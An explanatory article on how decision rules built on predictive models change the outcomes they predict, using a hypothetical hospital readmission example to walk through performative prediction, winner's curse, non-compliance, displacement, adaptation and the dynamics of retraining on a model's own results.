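# Predicting and Evaluating the Effects of Automated Decisions When Feedback Loops Are Present

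## What do ex ante prediction, ex post evaluation and feedback loop mean?

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use statistical models to decide, or help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a visit from a nurse. An *ex ante prediction* is an estimate, made before an organisation deploys such a system, of how a certain decision rule would change outcomes. An *ex post evaluation* is an estimate, made after deployment, of how the rule did change outcomes. The two estimates can differ because of bad data, poor implementation or a *feedback loop*, in which a system's decisions alter the outcomes, people or data that later decisions and evaluations depend on.

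A *decision rule* maps what an organisation knows about a case to the action it takes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest form, which compares a predicted probability with a threshold and acts on every case above it. Real rules are usually messier because a nurse or loan officer may overrule the score or consider facts the model didn't have. These habits are part of the rule, so two hospitals with the same software but different staff habits have different rules and should expect different effects.

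### A hospital that wants fewer readmissions

A hypothetical hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year. At discharge, a model estimates each patient's risk of being readmitted soon afterwards. It puts 2,000 patients at 30% and the other 8,000 at 10%, and flags everyone above 25%. Until now, no patients have routinely received follow-up at home. The hospital plans to offer it to the flagged patients, and a pilot trial suggests that follow-up lowers their risk from 30% to 20%.

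Without the new rule, the hospital should expect 600 readmissions among the flagged patients and 800 among the rest, or 1,400 in all. With the rule, it should expect 400 among the flagged patients and 1,200 in all. The *expected effect* is the predicted difference between outcomes with the rule and without it, here 200 fewer readmissions a year. This prediction needs a statement of uncertainty because a pilot covers a limited number of patients. If follow-up lowered the risk only to 25%, there would be 100 fewer readmissions instead of 200.

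The plan contains two different predictions, which people often confuse. The 30% figure is a prediction of an outcome, on the unstated assumption that the hospital carries on as before. The drop from 30% to 20% is a prediction of the effect of acting. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that systems of this kind forecast what the risk would be without them, and that their purpose is to prompt an action that will make the forecast wrong.

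Measuring the effect afterwards is a separate task, and harder than it looks. Suppose that a year later 400 of the 2,000 flagged patients have been readmitted. The model may have been right about the 30% risk, in which case follow-up prevented 200 readmissions. Or the winter may have been mild and the patients' risk only 20% even without follow-up, in which case the nurses prevented none. The count of 400 is consistent with both explanations. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that accuracy "can be a paradoxical notion" in such a setting, because more effective follow-up makes the original forecast look less accurate.

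The two stories differ in the *counterfactual outcome*, which is what would have happened to the same case under a different decision. Nobody can observe this outcome, because a patient either receives follow-up or does not. Every estimate of an effect therefore compares groups, using the outcomes of patients in one group in place of the missing outcomes in the other. This makes the evaluation a causal question. Deploying a predictive model is itself a causal intervention, as *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) puts it, much as giving a drug is.

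The comparison also has to specify the alternative to the rule. The hospital has no earlier rule, so "without the rule" means no routine follow-up. If the hospital were replacing an older model, the useful comparison would be with outcomes under that model, and the effect could be far smaller.

Two common measures of a model's quality assess only how well it predicts outcomes. *Calibration* means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Under the usual definition, given in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), the outcome occurs in exactly the predicted fraction of the cases that receive a given probability. The hospital's model is calibrated if, without follow-up, 600 of the 2,000 flagged patients and 800 of the other 8,000 come back. *Discrimination* is how well a score ranks cases that have the outcome above those that do not. It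 is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who came back had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The hospital's model, which has only two possible scores, reaches about 0.63.

A model can be well calibrated without separating high-risk from low-risk patients, or the reverse. If it gave every patient a risk of 14%, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its AUC would be 0.5 and it would be useless for choosing whom to visit. Neither calibration nor AUC measures the effect of follow-up. The 0.63 measured in the year before deployment would be the same whether the nurses later prevented 200 readmissions or none.

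To estimate the effect, the hospital needs *overlap*, which means that for each action the new rule would take, the data contain similar cases in which someone took that action. The hospital's own records lack overlap because they contain no routine follow-up, and another ten years of the same records would lack it too. The hospital knows about the drop to 20% only from the pilot.

### Predictions that change their own targets

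*Performativity* is the effect that using a prediction has on the outcome it predicts. It can move the outcome away from the prediction or toward it, and Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give a clinical example of each. A model's prediction that a patient will be readmitted is self-defeating when it triggers follow-up that prevents the readmission. A model that forecasts death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the prediction is self-fulfilling if the patient dies as a result.

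Whether a performative prediction does good depends on the outcome it produces and on what would have happened otherwise, not on whether it comes true. A self-defeating prediction can do harm. In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), a traffic service forecasts light traffic on a certain road, and drivers switch to it and fill it up. The forecast fails, and the drivers who trusted it sit in a queue. Self-fulfilling predictions can also do good. In an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968, researchers told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified certain pupils as about to bloom. The researchers had in fact picked those pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, the chosen pupils had gained more in IQ than their classmates. This result was good for them, but less good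 for the children whose teachers had heard no such prediction about them.

Which label applies can also depend on how the outcome is measured. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a philosophical analysis, distinguishes effects on the outcome itself from effects on its measurement. Suppose a system forecasts high crime in a district and the police send more patrols. If the crime rate is a count of police reports, the extra officers record more of the same behaviour and the forecast comes true. If crime is measured independently of the patrols and the patrols deter it, the same forecast fails. An ex post evaluation based on police reports would then suggest that the patrols had increased crime when they had reduced it.

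The same analysis distinguishes self-fulfilling predictions by their counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened without the prediction. Some predictions change the result, as when the pupil would have failed without the teacher's encouragement. Others change only how the result comes about, because the pupil would have found some other motivation and done well anyway. According to *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, the two are hard to tell apart in practice. In both cases the prediction comes true, which seldom prompts anyone to look for a mistake, so an accurate model can go on doing harm.

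### Kinds of feedback loop

According to Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, performative decisions, meaning those that change outcomes, create a feedback loop only if someone reuses the changed outcomes, for instance as data for retraining the model. In its first months, the hospital's follow-up only changes what happens to patients. The loop closes when the hospital retrains the model on that year's readmissions or uses them to evaluate it.

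Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops into five types, according to which part of the process the decision alters. They checked this scheme against 24 research papers. The hospital examples in the last column are invented.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example in Pagan and colleagues | The hospital's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Patients who find the follow-up intrusive choose another hospital next time |
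| Individual | A person's real characteristics | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions | A nurse teaches a patient to manage heart failure, and later risks fall |
| Feature | The recorded characteristics that the model takes as input | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Each visit adds an entry to the record, and the number of entries feeds the next score |
| ML model | The data available for retraining or validation | A lender sees repayment only from people who received loans | The hospital retrains only on patients whose recovery it knows about, mostly those the nurses visited |
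| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | Follow-up prevents a readmission, and the hospital retrains on the lower count |

The individual and feature loops are the easiest to confuse. A borrower's credit score can rise without the borrower becoming any better at repaying, and someone evaluating the system may then mistake a change in the record for a change in the person.

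Any loop becomes *adversarial* when the people subject to the decisions respond strategically to improve their chances of getting the decision they want. The response may be a real improvement, as when applicants study and arrive at college better prepared, or it may be cosmetic, as when they only drill for the entrance exam. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak that closely fits the hospital case, a patient who knows that high-risk patients get extra care exaggerates symptoms in the discharge interview. Pagan and colleagues found adversarial examples in the literature only for individual and feature loops, and they acknowledge that many papers are vague about which of the two is involved.

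One system can contain several loops at once, and lending, on their account, can contain all five. This makes evaluation harder, because a measured change in defaults may combine changes in who applies, how applicants behave, and whose repayments the bank can see.

Many writers also call loops "positive" or "negative". In systems theory a positive loop amplifies a disturbance and a negative loop dampens it, but elsewhere the same words often mean desirable and undesirable, so "reinforcing" and "balancing" are safer. Readers still cannot tell from these labels whether a loop does damage, and in Pagan and colleagues' simulations of a recommender system, one loop did harm and another helped. In one simulation, a platform of 1,000 users held two groups of nearly equal size, one less interested in a certain video. Users who did not get the recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely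 to come from whichever group was then larger. After 10,000 steps the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. In another, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, and a feature loop gradually corrected the error because every round brought new, accurate evidence of what users liked. The researchers chose the rules of both simulations, so the results illustrate what loops can do but not how often they do it.

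### How the idea developed

Long before machine learning, people worried that forecasts could change the outcomes they predict. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting by theory and statistics alone was impossible, because an authoritative forecast would cause economic activity that invalidated it.

Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) describes a sound bank that fails in 1932 because its depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. He contrasts this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. The person who spread the rumour can then point to the bankruptcy as proof, which Merton calls a "reign of error". In the terms used above, the rumour matches the ex post record, and we can see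 that it was wrong only by comparing that record with the counterfactual outcome, in which the bank would have survived for years. In a footnote, Merton also names the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which is a prediction that makes itself false.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, separately in the same year, partly answered Morgenstern. They showed that a public forecast can still come true after everyone has reacted to it, provided that the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. In an invented election with an underdog effect, a forecast of 60% for a candidate might make supporters complacent and yield 55% of the vote, while a forecast of 40% might rouse them and yield 60%. If the response between those points is a straight line, a forecast of 56% yields exactly 56%. The general proof relies on the same idea,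 that an unbroken curve from one side of a square to the opposite side must cross the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

The result has limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a more detailed model of an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 result also concerns only whether a forecast could come true, not whether the outcome would be good.

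In the 1970s, economists used large statistical models that forecast the economy well over short periods to simulate new policies, such as accepting permanently higher inflation in return for lower unemployment. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas accepted that the models forecast well but argued that this was no evidence that the simulations were right. The models' equations describe how people behave given what they expect. A new policy changes those expectations, so people behave differently and the old equations no longer hold. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

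The hospital faces a similar problem, because a good record at predicting readmissions is not evidence about the effect of follow-up. The parallel is loose, since Lucas's households adjust because they anticipate the policy, while a nurse's visit can affect a patient who didn't expect it. At the hospital, anticipation matters mainly in the case of the patient who exaggerates symptoms.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020, revised 2021) applied the word "performative" to models whose predictions change the outcomes they aim to predict. The word goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it in 1962 for utterances meant to bring about an action rather than describe something. Engineers had long noticed that data seem to drift once a model is in use, and had dealt with this by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues attributed some of the drift to the model itself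 and worked out mathematically where repeated retraining leads.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish the machine learning setting from the older one. Morgenstern's work and the 1954 papers concern a single public forecast about a whole economy or electorate. In machine learning, each prediction affects one person, and the change in the population is the sum of these effects. The hospital's scores have an effect because a nurse acts on them, even if the hospital never publishes a forecast.

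## Why can the predicted effect of a decision rule differ from what happens?

The hospital's forecast of 200 fewer readmissions could be wrong for at least six reasons. Some involve feedback loops, but the forecast could also fail because someone misread the old records, relied on a pilot that did well by chance, or assumed that nurses would follow the software's suggestions.

### Mistaking risk for effect

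In the mid-1990s a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset the project's neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older and simpler method. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the researchers chose logistic regression anyway. Another of the project's models was a set of readable if-then rules, and according to one of them, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

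Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Outside hospital, their risk would have been much higher. A rule that kept "low-risk" patients out of hospital would therefore have denied asthmatics the treatment that had lowered their death rate. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. Because nobody could interpret the networks, nobody could tell what other misleading patterns they might have learned.

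Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on one of the old datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. The model had the highest AUC of the five methods they compared, about 0.86, and it too scored asthma as protective. It also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the original project had missed. The researchers suspected that patients with these conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed this.

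A high AUC does not show that the model is safe for deciding treatment. The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so the asthma pattern makes the predictions for them more accurate. In a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) said that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under the usual care, but that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Developers can delete the asthma term or reverse its sign, relying on medical judgement. Nearly every asthmatic in the records went to intensive care, so the data lack the overlap needed to estimate what happens to those who stay at home.

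Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, treat the pneumonia case as a potential self-defeating prophecy, but note that the unexpected deaths would at least alert the doctors. They worry more about self-fulfilling predictions, as when a job centre withholds training from people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, who then stay unemployed. They had earlier found in Swiss administrative data that high-risk workers were less likely to be assigned to the most effective programmes, although these workers stood to gain the most from them. In both examples, the feedback loop started before any model existed, because decisions by doctors and caseworkers shaped the outcomes from which developers later estimated risk.

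Even without any such history, the patients at highest risk may also not be the ones follow-up helps most. Suppose the hospital's 2,000 flagged patients form two equal groups. Follow-up lowers the risk of readmission from 40% to 34% in the first group, who are frail, and from 20% to 6% in the second. The average risk still falls from 30% to 20%, as in the pilot. If the budget then shrinks to 1,000 patients and the hospital keeps the riskiest, it prevents 60 readmissions, whereas visiting the second group would have prevented 140.

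### Picking the luckiest option

Suppose the hospital had tested ten versions of follow-up in ten small pilots, and none of them worked. Each pilot's estimated effect would then differ from zero only by chance. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With 260 patients in each arm of a pilot, the standard error is about four percentage points, so the best-looking version would appear to cut the readmission rate by about six points. The hospital would then forecast about 120 fewer readmissions a year, but the follow-up would prevent none.

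Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. It arises whenever people use the same data to choose an option and to estimate its effect, because the choice favours options whose results are high partly by chance (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, *Valuing Winners*, 2026).

Selecting changes whose estimated effects clear a threshold exaggerates those effects, just as selecting the change with the highest estimate does. Technology companies test changes to their products in *A/B tests*, which show the new version to some users at random and the old version to the rest, and they often launch only the changes that clear a threshold. Let θ be the true effect, σ the standard error, c the threshold and z = (c − θ)/σ. Among the changes that pass, the average estimate exceeds the true effect by σ·φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), where φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z and Φ(z) is the area to its left. The exaggeration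 mainly affects weak effects in noisy tests. With the common threshold of 1.96 standard errors, a change with no true effect that passes will have an average estimate of 2.3 standard errors. The average is 2.5 for a true effect of one standard error and 4.05 for a true effect of four.

Airbnb faced this problem when adding up the effects of the features it had launched, because the total included the luck in each feature's estimate. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, estimate the total without this bias and get its margin of error by recomputing it on resampled data. Their method doesn't correct the estimates for single features. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, set out to do that at Meta. They shrink each estimate towards zero by multiplying it by v/(v + σ²), where v reflects how widely true effects varied in past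 experiments, so noisy estimates shrink a lot and precise ones only slightly. They also make v grow with the estimate, so very large estimates barely change. In 167 experiments that Meta repeated on new users, the shrunken estimates differed from the second result by 21% less, on average, than the raw ones did.

In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) reran tests of four popular website changes, including rounded buttons and faster pages, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. The effects in all eight tests were substantially smaller than previously claimed. Only two tests showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and one showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The researchers acknowledge that some of the changes may work better in certain conditions, but think it more likely that many of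 the original experiments were too small.

*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) finds that a company's rule for deciding what to launch can look good on past experiments by relying on spurious correlations, then do badly on new ones. This bias persists even with infinitely many experiments if each has a limited number of users.

The problem gets worse when an organisation has not run an experiment and uses a model to estimate what would have happened under other decisions. A search for the best rule will favour actions whose benefits the model overestimates, and using the same model to evaluate the rule leaves that error uncorrected. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a real problem, assigning refugees to cities to raise their employment, but designed the simulation so that no assignment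 could beat a random one. The usual model-based method still estimated employment gains of about 60%. Published estimates of the employment gains from refugee matching range from 22% to 75%.

Splitting the data, with one model to choose the rule and another to score it, did not reliably help. Both models may be wrong in the same direction about the rarely tried actions that the new rule favours. Bastani and colleagues collected 55 papers on data-driven decisions from *Management Science*, and all but two used model-based scoring. Their simulation does not prove that refugee matching fails. After they shared their criticism, one of the teams behind the published estimates produced new estimates that do not rely on a model, and these support a real gain.

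None of this involves a feedback loop. The forecast was too high from the start, whether or not anyone later used the rule.

### Staff who don't follow the score

When nurses ignore the flags, the hospital is using a different rule from the one in its forecast. If half of the 2,000 flagged patients get follow-up, and the nurses choose them without regard to who would benefit, readmissions fall by 100, not 200. The effect also depends on which patients get follow-up. With the two groups described earlier, nurses would prevent 60 readmissions if they visited only the frail half and 140 if they visited only the other half.

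*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot, published in 2009, in which researchers gave a randomly chosen group of employment caseworkers a tool that suggested the programme with the best estimated effect for each job seeker. The tool's designers had avoided confusing risk with effect, but the caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions, so the tool had little chance to change anything.

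This sort of non-compliance can occur without a feedback loop, for example when a nurse is short of time. But a loop can form if a system makes its users less attentive. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The program missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Staff who see that many alerts may stop reacting to them, in which case false alarms reduce the benefit of later correct alerts.

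The intended beneficiaries may not cooperate either. In 2006 the French employment ministry launched intensive job counselling for educated young people who had been out of work for months, which economists studied in a randomised experiment. Only 35% of those assigned to the programme enrolled, according to the research network J-PAL, possibly because nearly half of the participants already had a job when they got the offer. Among unemployed men, an offer of counselling raised the chance of finding a durable job by 5.1 percentage points, while the estimated effect on the men who took part was 11.6 points. An agency that multiplied the larger figure by the number of men it planned to invite would predict more than twice the actual increase in men finding durable jobs.

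### Gains at other people's expense

Even the 5.1 points overstate what the French programme achieved, and the experiment is unusual because its designers could measure the overstatement. Counselling may help one job seeker get a job that another would have filled. If so, the programme makes things worse for people who don't receive counselling, which widens the gap between the two groups and makes the programme look more effective than it is.

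To measure this, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, drew lots twice. They sorted 235 local job markets into sets of five similar ones and randomly varied the share of eligible job seekers who would get an offer: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. Within each market, a second lottery picked the individuals. The researchers could therefore compare people without an offer in markets where the programme was running with people in markets where it was not. In slides from the same year, Crépon and colleagues reported these differences in the share of unemployed participants who found a durable fixed-term job, in percentage points:

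| Comparison | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer against no offer, in the same markets | +2.8 | +5.1 | +1.6 |
| No offer, against markets without the programme | −0.9 | −3.9 | +0.8 |
| Offer, against markets without the programme | +1.9 | +1.2 | +2.4 |

An ordinary trial would have produced only the top row, and the programme would have looked like a clear success for men, even though most of the gap came from losses among the men without an offer. The men's net gain of 1.2 points is small enough to be due to chance. Displacement was heavier where men competed mainly with other educated job seekers. In the quarter of the job market where this competition was strongest, men with an offer did 8.9 points better than men without one, but the men without one did 10.6 points worse than their counterparts in markets the programme had not reached. The researchers found no displacement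 among women, a result that surprised them and that they could not explain.

According to a rough calculation in the slides, the number of jobs gained was about twice the number lost. The programme had "very little net benefits", according to the working paper, because the gains were also temporary. People with an offer had an advantage of 2.5 points after eight months, but it had disappeared after twelve, according to J-PAL's summary.

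Similar errors occur wherever people in a test compete for the same things. Holtz and Aral (2020), in *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference*, cite an email marketing experiment at eBay in which simply comparing the test and control groups exaggerated the effect about twofold. A pilot may also be too small to cause visible displacement even though the full programme causes a lot. *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* uses an economic model to predict that a large-scale rollout of a different job-search programme would raise total unemployment by half a percentage point.

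At the hospital, the scarce resource is nursing time. Suppose the nurses for the new visits come from clinics that look after the other 8,000 patients, whose risk then rises from 10% to 11%. That adds 80 readmissions, so the rule prevents 120 overall, but an evaluation of only the flagged patients would still show 200. Displacement becomes a feedback loop when an organisation judges its rule by comparison with the people the rule has harmed, because that harm makes the rule look more effective.

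### People who adapt

A/B tests often run for a few weeks, but people may take much longer to change their habits. At Google, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how users learn to ignore or notice the advertisements on the company's search page. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, they call these changes ads blindness and ads sightedness.

The revenue from a search page is the number of searches, times the advertisements shown per search, times the chance of a click on each, times the price of a click. Adding advertisements immediately raises the number shown per search, but the other factors may change later, as users grow tired of poor advertisements. In a hypothetical example, a site shows 10% more advertisements, and its revenue rises by 10% in a two-week test. Over the following months, its users become 12% less likely to click on any advertisement.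 Revenue is then 1.10 × 0.88, or about 97% of its original level, so the change reduces revenue in the long run even though the test correctly measured an increase in the first two weeks.

An experimenter can isolate this kind of learning by showing two random groups different numbers of advertisements for some months and then showing both groups the same page. Any difference in clicking must then come from what the users have learned. The Google paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, reports that blindness and sightedness depend on the quality of the advertisements people have already seen or clicked on, meaning their relevance and the quality of the pages they link to. The team used this finding to build a model that predicts the long-run effect from short-run measurements. The blogger glinden (2022), in *Focus on the Long-term*, writes that Google cut advertising on mobile devices by half because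 of this work, and that showing fewer advertisements made the company more money in the long run.

Companies still struggle to measure the outcomes they care about. Even with millions of users, the replications by Kohavi and colleagues were too small to detect effects on revenue or purchases within a practical time, so the team measured clicks and items added to shopping carts. The Google study gives reason to doubt evidence from short tests of clicks. Stopping measurement early would also have given a misleading result for the French counselling programme, which showed an advantage at eight months but none after twelve.

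Google's users could adapt without knowing anything about a rule, but other people adapt on purpose. Zezulka and Genin give the example of people who open new lines of credit to improve their credit score. They consider such reactions across a whole population hard to predict with any precision.

A strategic response can make a rule look better while it does less good. Suppose 500 of the hospital's low-risk patients learn which symptoms to report and get themselves flagged. The hospital now has 2,500 flagged patients for 2,000 places, and if it fills them at random, about 400 go to people whose true risk is 10%. If follow-up cuts anyone's risk by a third, it now prevents about 173 readmissions, down from 200. Yet only about 347 of the visited patients are readmitted, fewer than the 400 forecast, because the group now includes healthier people. Slow learning and deliberate gaming are both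 feedback loops. Retraining the model on the changed behaviour creates a separate problem.

### Changes from outside

Sometimes the forecast of the effect is sound, but something unrelated changes the outcome. Suppose a bad flu season raises the flagged patients' risk from 30% to 33%, and follow-up still cuts it by a third, to 22%. The hospital counts 440 readmissions, compares them with the 600 it expected without follow-up, and concludes that it prevented 160. It actually prevented 220, because 660 patients would have been readmitted that season without follow-up.

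The effect of a new decision rule is hard to separate from the effects of other reforms, because the same people often introduce both at once. New Jersey adopted an algorithmic risk assessment for defendants in 2017 as part of an effort to rely less on cash bail. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%, but warn that such successes are difficult to separate from the wider movement to reform prosecution, whose supporters wanted fewer people in jail with or without an algorithm. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the entire fall to the algorithm.

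An outside event can also alter the effect itself. The French experiment was under way during the downturn of September 2008. Lotteries decided who got an offer, so the recession did not bias the comparison between groups. But an effect measured in a recession may differ from the effect in better times. In the weaker job markets, unemployed men without an offer did 5.5 points worse where the programme was running than where it was not. In the stronger markets the gap was 1.7 points, which could be chance. A forecast based on one economic climate can therefore fail in another without any feedback loop, even if nobody has adapted and the staff do as they did before.

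### What each cause leaves in the data

Suppose the hospital counts 500 readmissions among its 2,000 flagged patients instead of the expected 400. Perhaps the nurses visited only half of them. Perhaps they visited everyone, but the pilot overestimated the benefit by chance and follow-up lowers the risk only to 25%. Or perhaps follow-up cut the risk by a third, as forecast, but a hard winter had raised the risk without follow-up to 37.5%. All three explanations are consistent with 500 readmissions, but the rule prevented 100 readmissions in the first two cases and 250 in the third.

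A total alone can't show which of the six causes is responsible. Dated outcomes for patients the rule selected and for those it passed over help a little. An outside change will often affect both groups at once, displacement harms the patients who were passed over, and slow adaptation builds up over months. These patterns are only hints, because a heatwave may harm only frail patients, and nurses who gradually lose interest in the flags produce the same drift as patients who gradually change their habits. A lucky pilot and unfollowed scores are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases the effect is smaller than predicted from the first day onward. The hospital can only distinguish them if it has a record of which patients were actually visited.

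| Cause | Feedback loop? | Trace in the outcomes | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk mistaken for effect | Often, through earlier treatment decisions | Unexpected harm among "low-risk" cases that lose help; no surprise at all if "high-risk" cases lose it | The treatment each past case received |
| Chance and selection | No | Effect too small from the start | The number of options tried, and a repeat trial of the winner |
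| Scores not followed | Only if the system wears out its users' attention | Effect too small from the start, or fading as attention fades | A log of who received the action |
| Gains at others' expense | Yes, if the evaluation uses the people harmed as its comparison | Worse outcomes among people the rule passed over | Places where the rule covers different shares of people |
| Adaptation | Yes | Effect drifts over time; with gaming, flagged cases may look healthier than forecast | Long-exposed people compared with new ones, and independent checks of what people report |
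| Outside change | No | Outcomes often shift inside and outside the rule together | Similar cases without the rule in the same period |

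## What happens when a system is retrained on the results of its own decisions?

Suppose follow-up at the hospital works exactly as the pilot suggested. In the first year, 400 of the 2,000 flagged patients (20%) are readmitted, and the hospital retrains its model on that year's records. The new model predicts a 20% risk for similar patients, which is below the 25% threshold, so none of them gets follow-up in the second year. Their risk returns to 30%, and 600 are readmitted. After the next retraining, the model flags these patients again. Total readmissions then alternate between 1,200 and 1,400, and the rule prevents an average of 100 a year instead of 200.

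Each model is accurate for the year it was trained on but wrong about the following year. Keeping the older records wouldn't help. If the hospital trained on all records from the last year before deployment onward, the group's average rate after one year of follow-up would be 25%. That is not above the threshold, so follow-up would stop. A year without follow-up would raise the average to 26.7%, and follow-up would resume. The next year's results would bring the average back to exactly 25%, and follow-up would stop again.

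Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give a general analysis of what they call naive updating, in which analysts fit a new risk score to the latest records and replace the old score with it, ignoring that doctors acted on the old one. The old score estimates the risk when nobody acts on a score. The new score estimates the risk that remains after doctors have acted on the old one, so it becomes wrong once the old one is withdrawn. In their influenza example, a high predicted risk leads to mass vaccination, which lowers the risk, and a model fitted to the new data then suggests that vaccination is unnecessary. In another example, a score correctly shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors take patients off it. If analysts then match the original prescriptions with the later admissions, the drug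 looks safer than it is.

Liley and colleagues' proof assumes that a higher score always prompts more help and that more help lowers the risk. Successive scores for the same kind of patient are therefore alternately too high and too low. Roughly, the swings die out if one extra point on the score lowers the resulting risk by less than a point. If it lowers the risk by a point or more around the level where score and risk would agree, the scores end up oscillating between two values. The proof also assumes that the risk changes smoothly with the score, but the hospital's threshold makes it change abruptly. Moving a patient's score from 25% to 26% lowers the risk by ten points, and no score matches the risk that results from it.

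The hospital could avoid the cycle by keeping the old flags and using the new model only to decide who needs help beyond follow-up. The 20% figure would then be correct, because it describes patients who get follow-up. Liley and colleagues study this option in a part of their paper that did not go through peer review. They find that the scores can converge but can also become chaotic under reasonable assumptions.

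### The mathematics of repeated retraining

Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 framework covers the hospital's cycle and many others. In it, θ stands for the numbers that define a model, such as the weights it gives to age and past admissions. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the population of cases, with their characteristics and outcomes, that results from deploying model θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed population, but here each model can produce a different one.

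A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a single case z. Write Risk(θ, D(θ′)) for the average loss of model θ on the population that some model θ′ produces. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the population that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ*)) of all models θ. A stable model is the best predictor for the population it produces, so retraining on that population returns the same model. Each round of retraining replaces the current model, θₜ, with θₜ₊₁, the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

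Perdomo and colleagues proved that this sequence converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the population to the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, their populations differ by at most ε × d in earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if this factor is below 1. The researchers showed that the theorem needs all of its conditions by constructing, for each one, a case that violates it and in which retraining never settles.

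Suppose the hospital publishes one forecast f, in per cent, for a group of patients, and its staff do more when the forecast is higher, so that the realised rate is 30 − f/2. The first forecast, from records in which nobody acted, is 30. The realised rate is then 15, which becomes the second forecast. The next two forecasts are 22.5 and 18.75, and the sequence settles at 20, because 30 − 20/2 = 20. The distance from 20 halves each time, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 to 1.25. If the loss is the squared error, β and γ both equal 2, so the condition for convergence is ε < 1, which holds here because ε is 1/2.

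If the staff react more strongly and the realised rate is 50 − 1.5f, a forecast of 20 would still come true, but retraining moves the forecasts away from 20. Starting from 22, they run 17, 24.5, 13.25, 30.1, 4.8 and 42.8, each one and a half times as far from 20 as the one before. The formula would next give a negative number, but a rate cannot fall below 0, so the forecasts alternate between 0 and 50 from then on.

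### Why a stable model need not be a good one

A hypothetical lender's customers would default at a rate of 10% if they paid ordinary interest. The lender charges more when the forecast is higher, which raises the default rate to 10 + f/2, where f is the forecast in percent. Repeated retraining gives forecasts of 10%, 15%, 17.5%, 18.75% and so on, settling at 20%. The hospital's forecasts also settled at 20%, and both forecasts are accurate at that point. But the hospital's use of its forecast cut the rate from 30% to 20%, while the lender's raised it from 10% to 20%. Someone at the lender who saw defaults rise from year to year could easily blame the economy and keep retraining.

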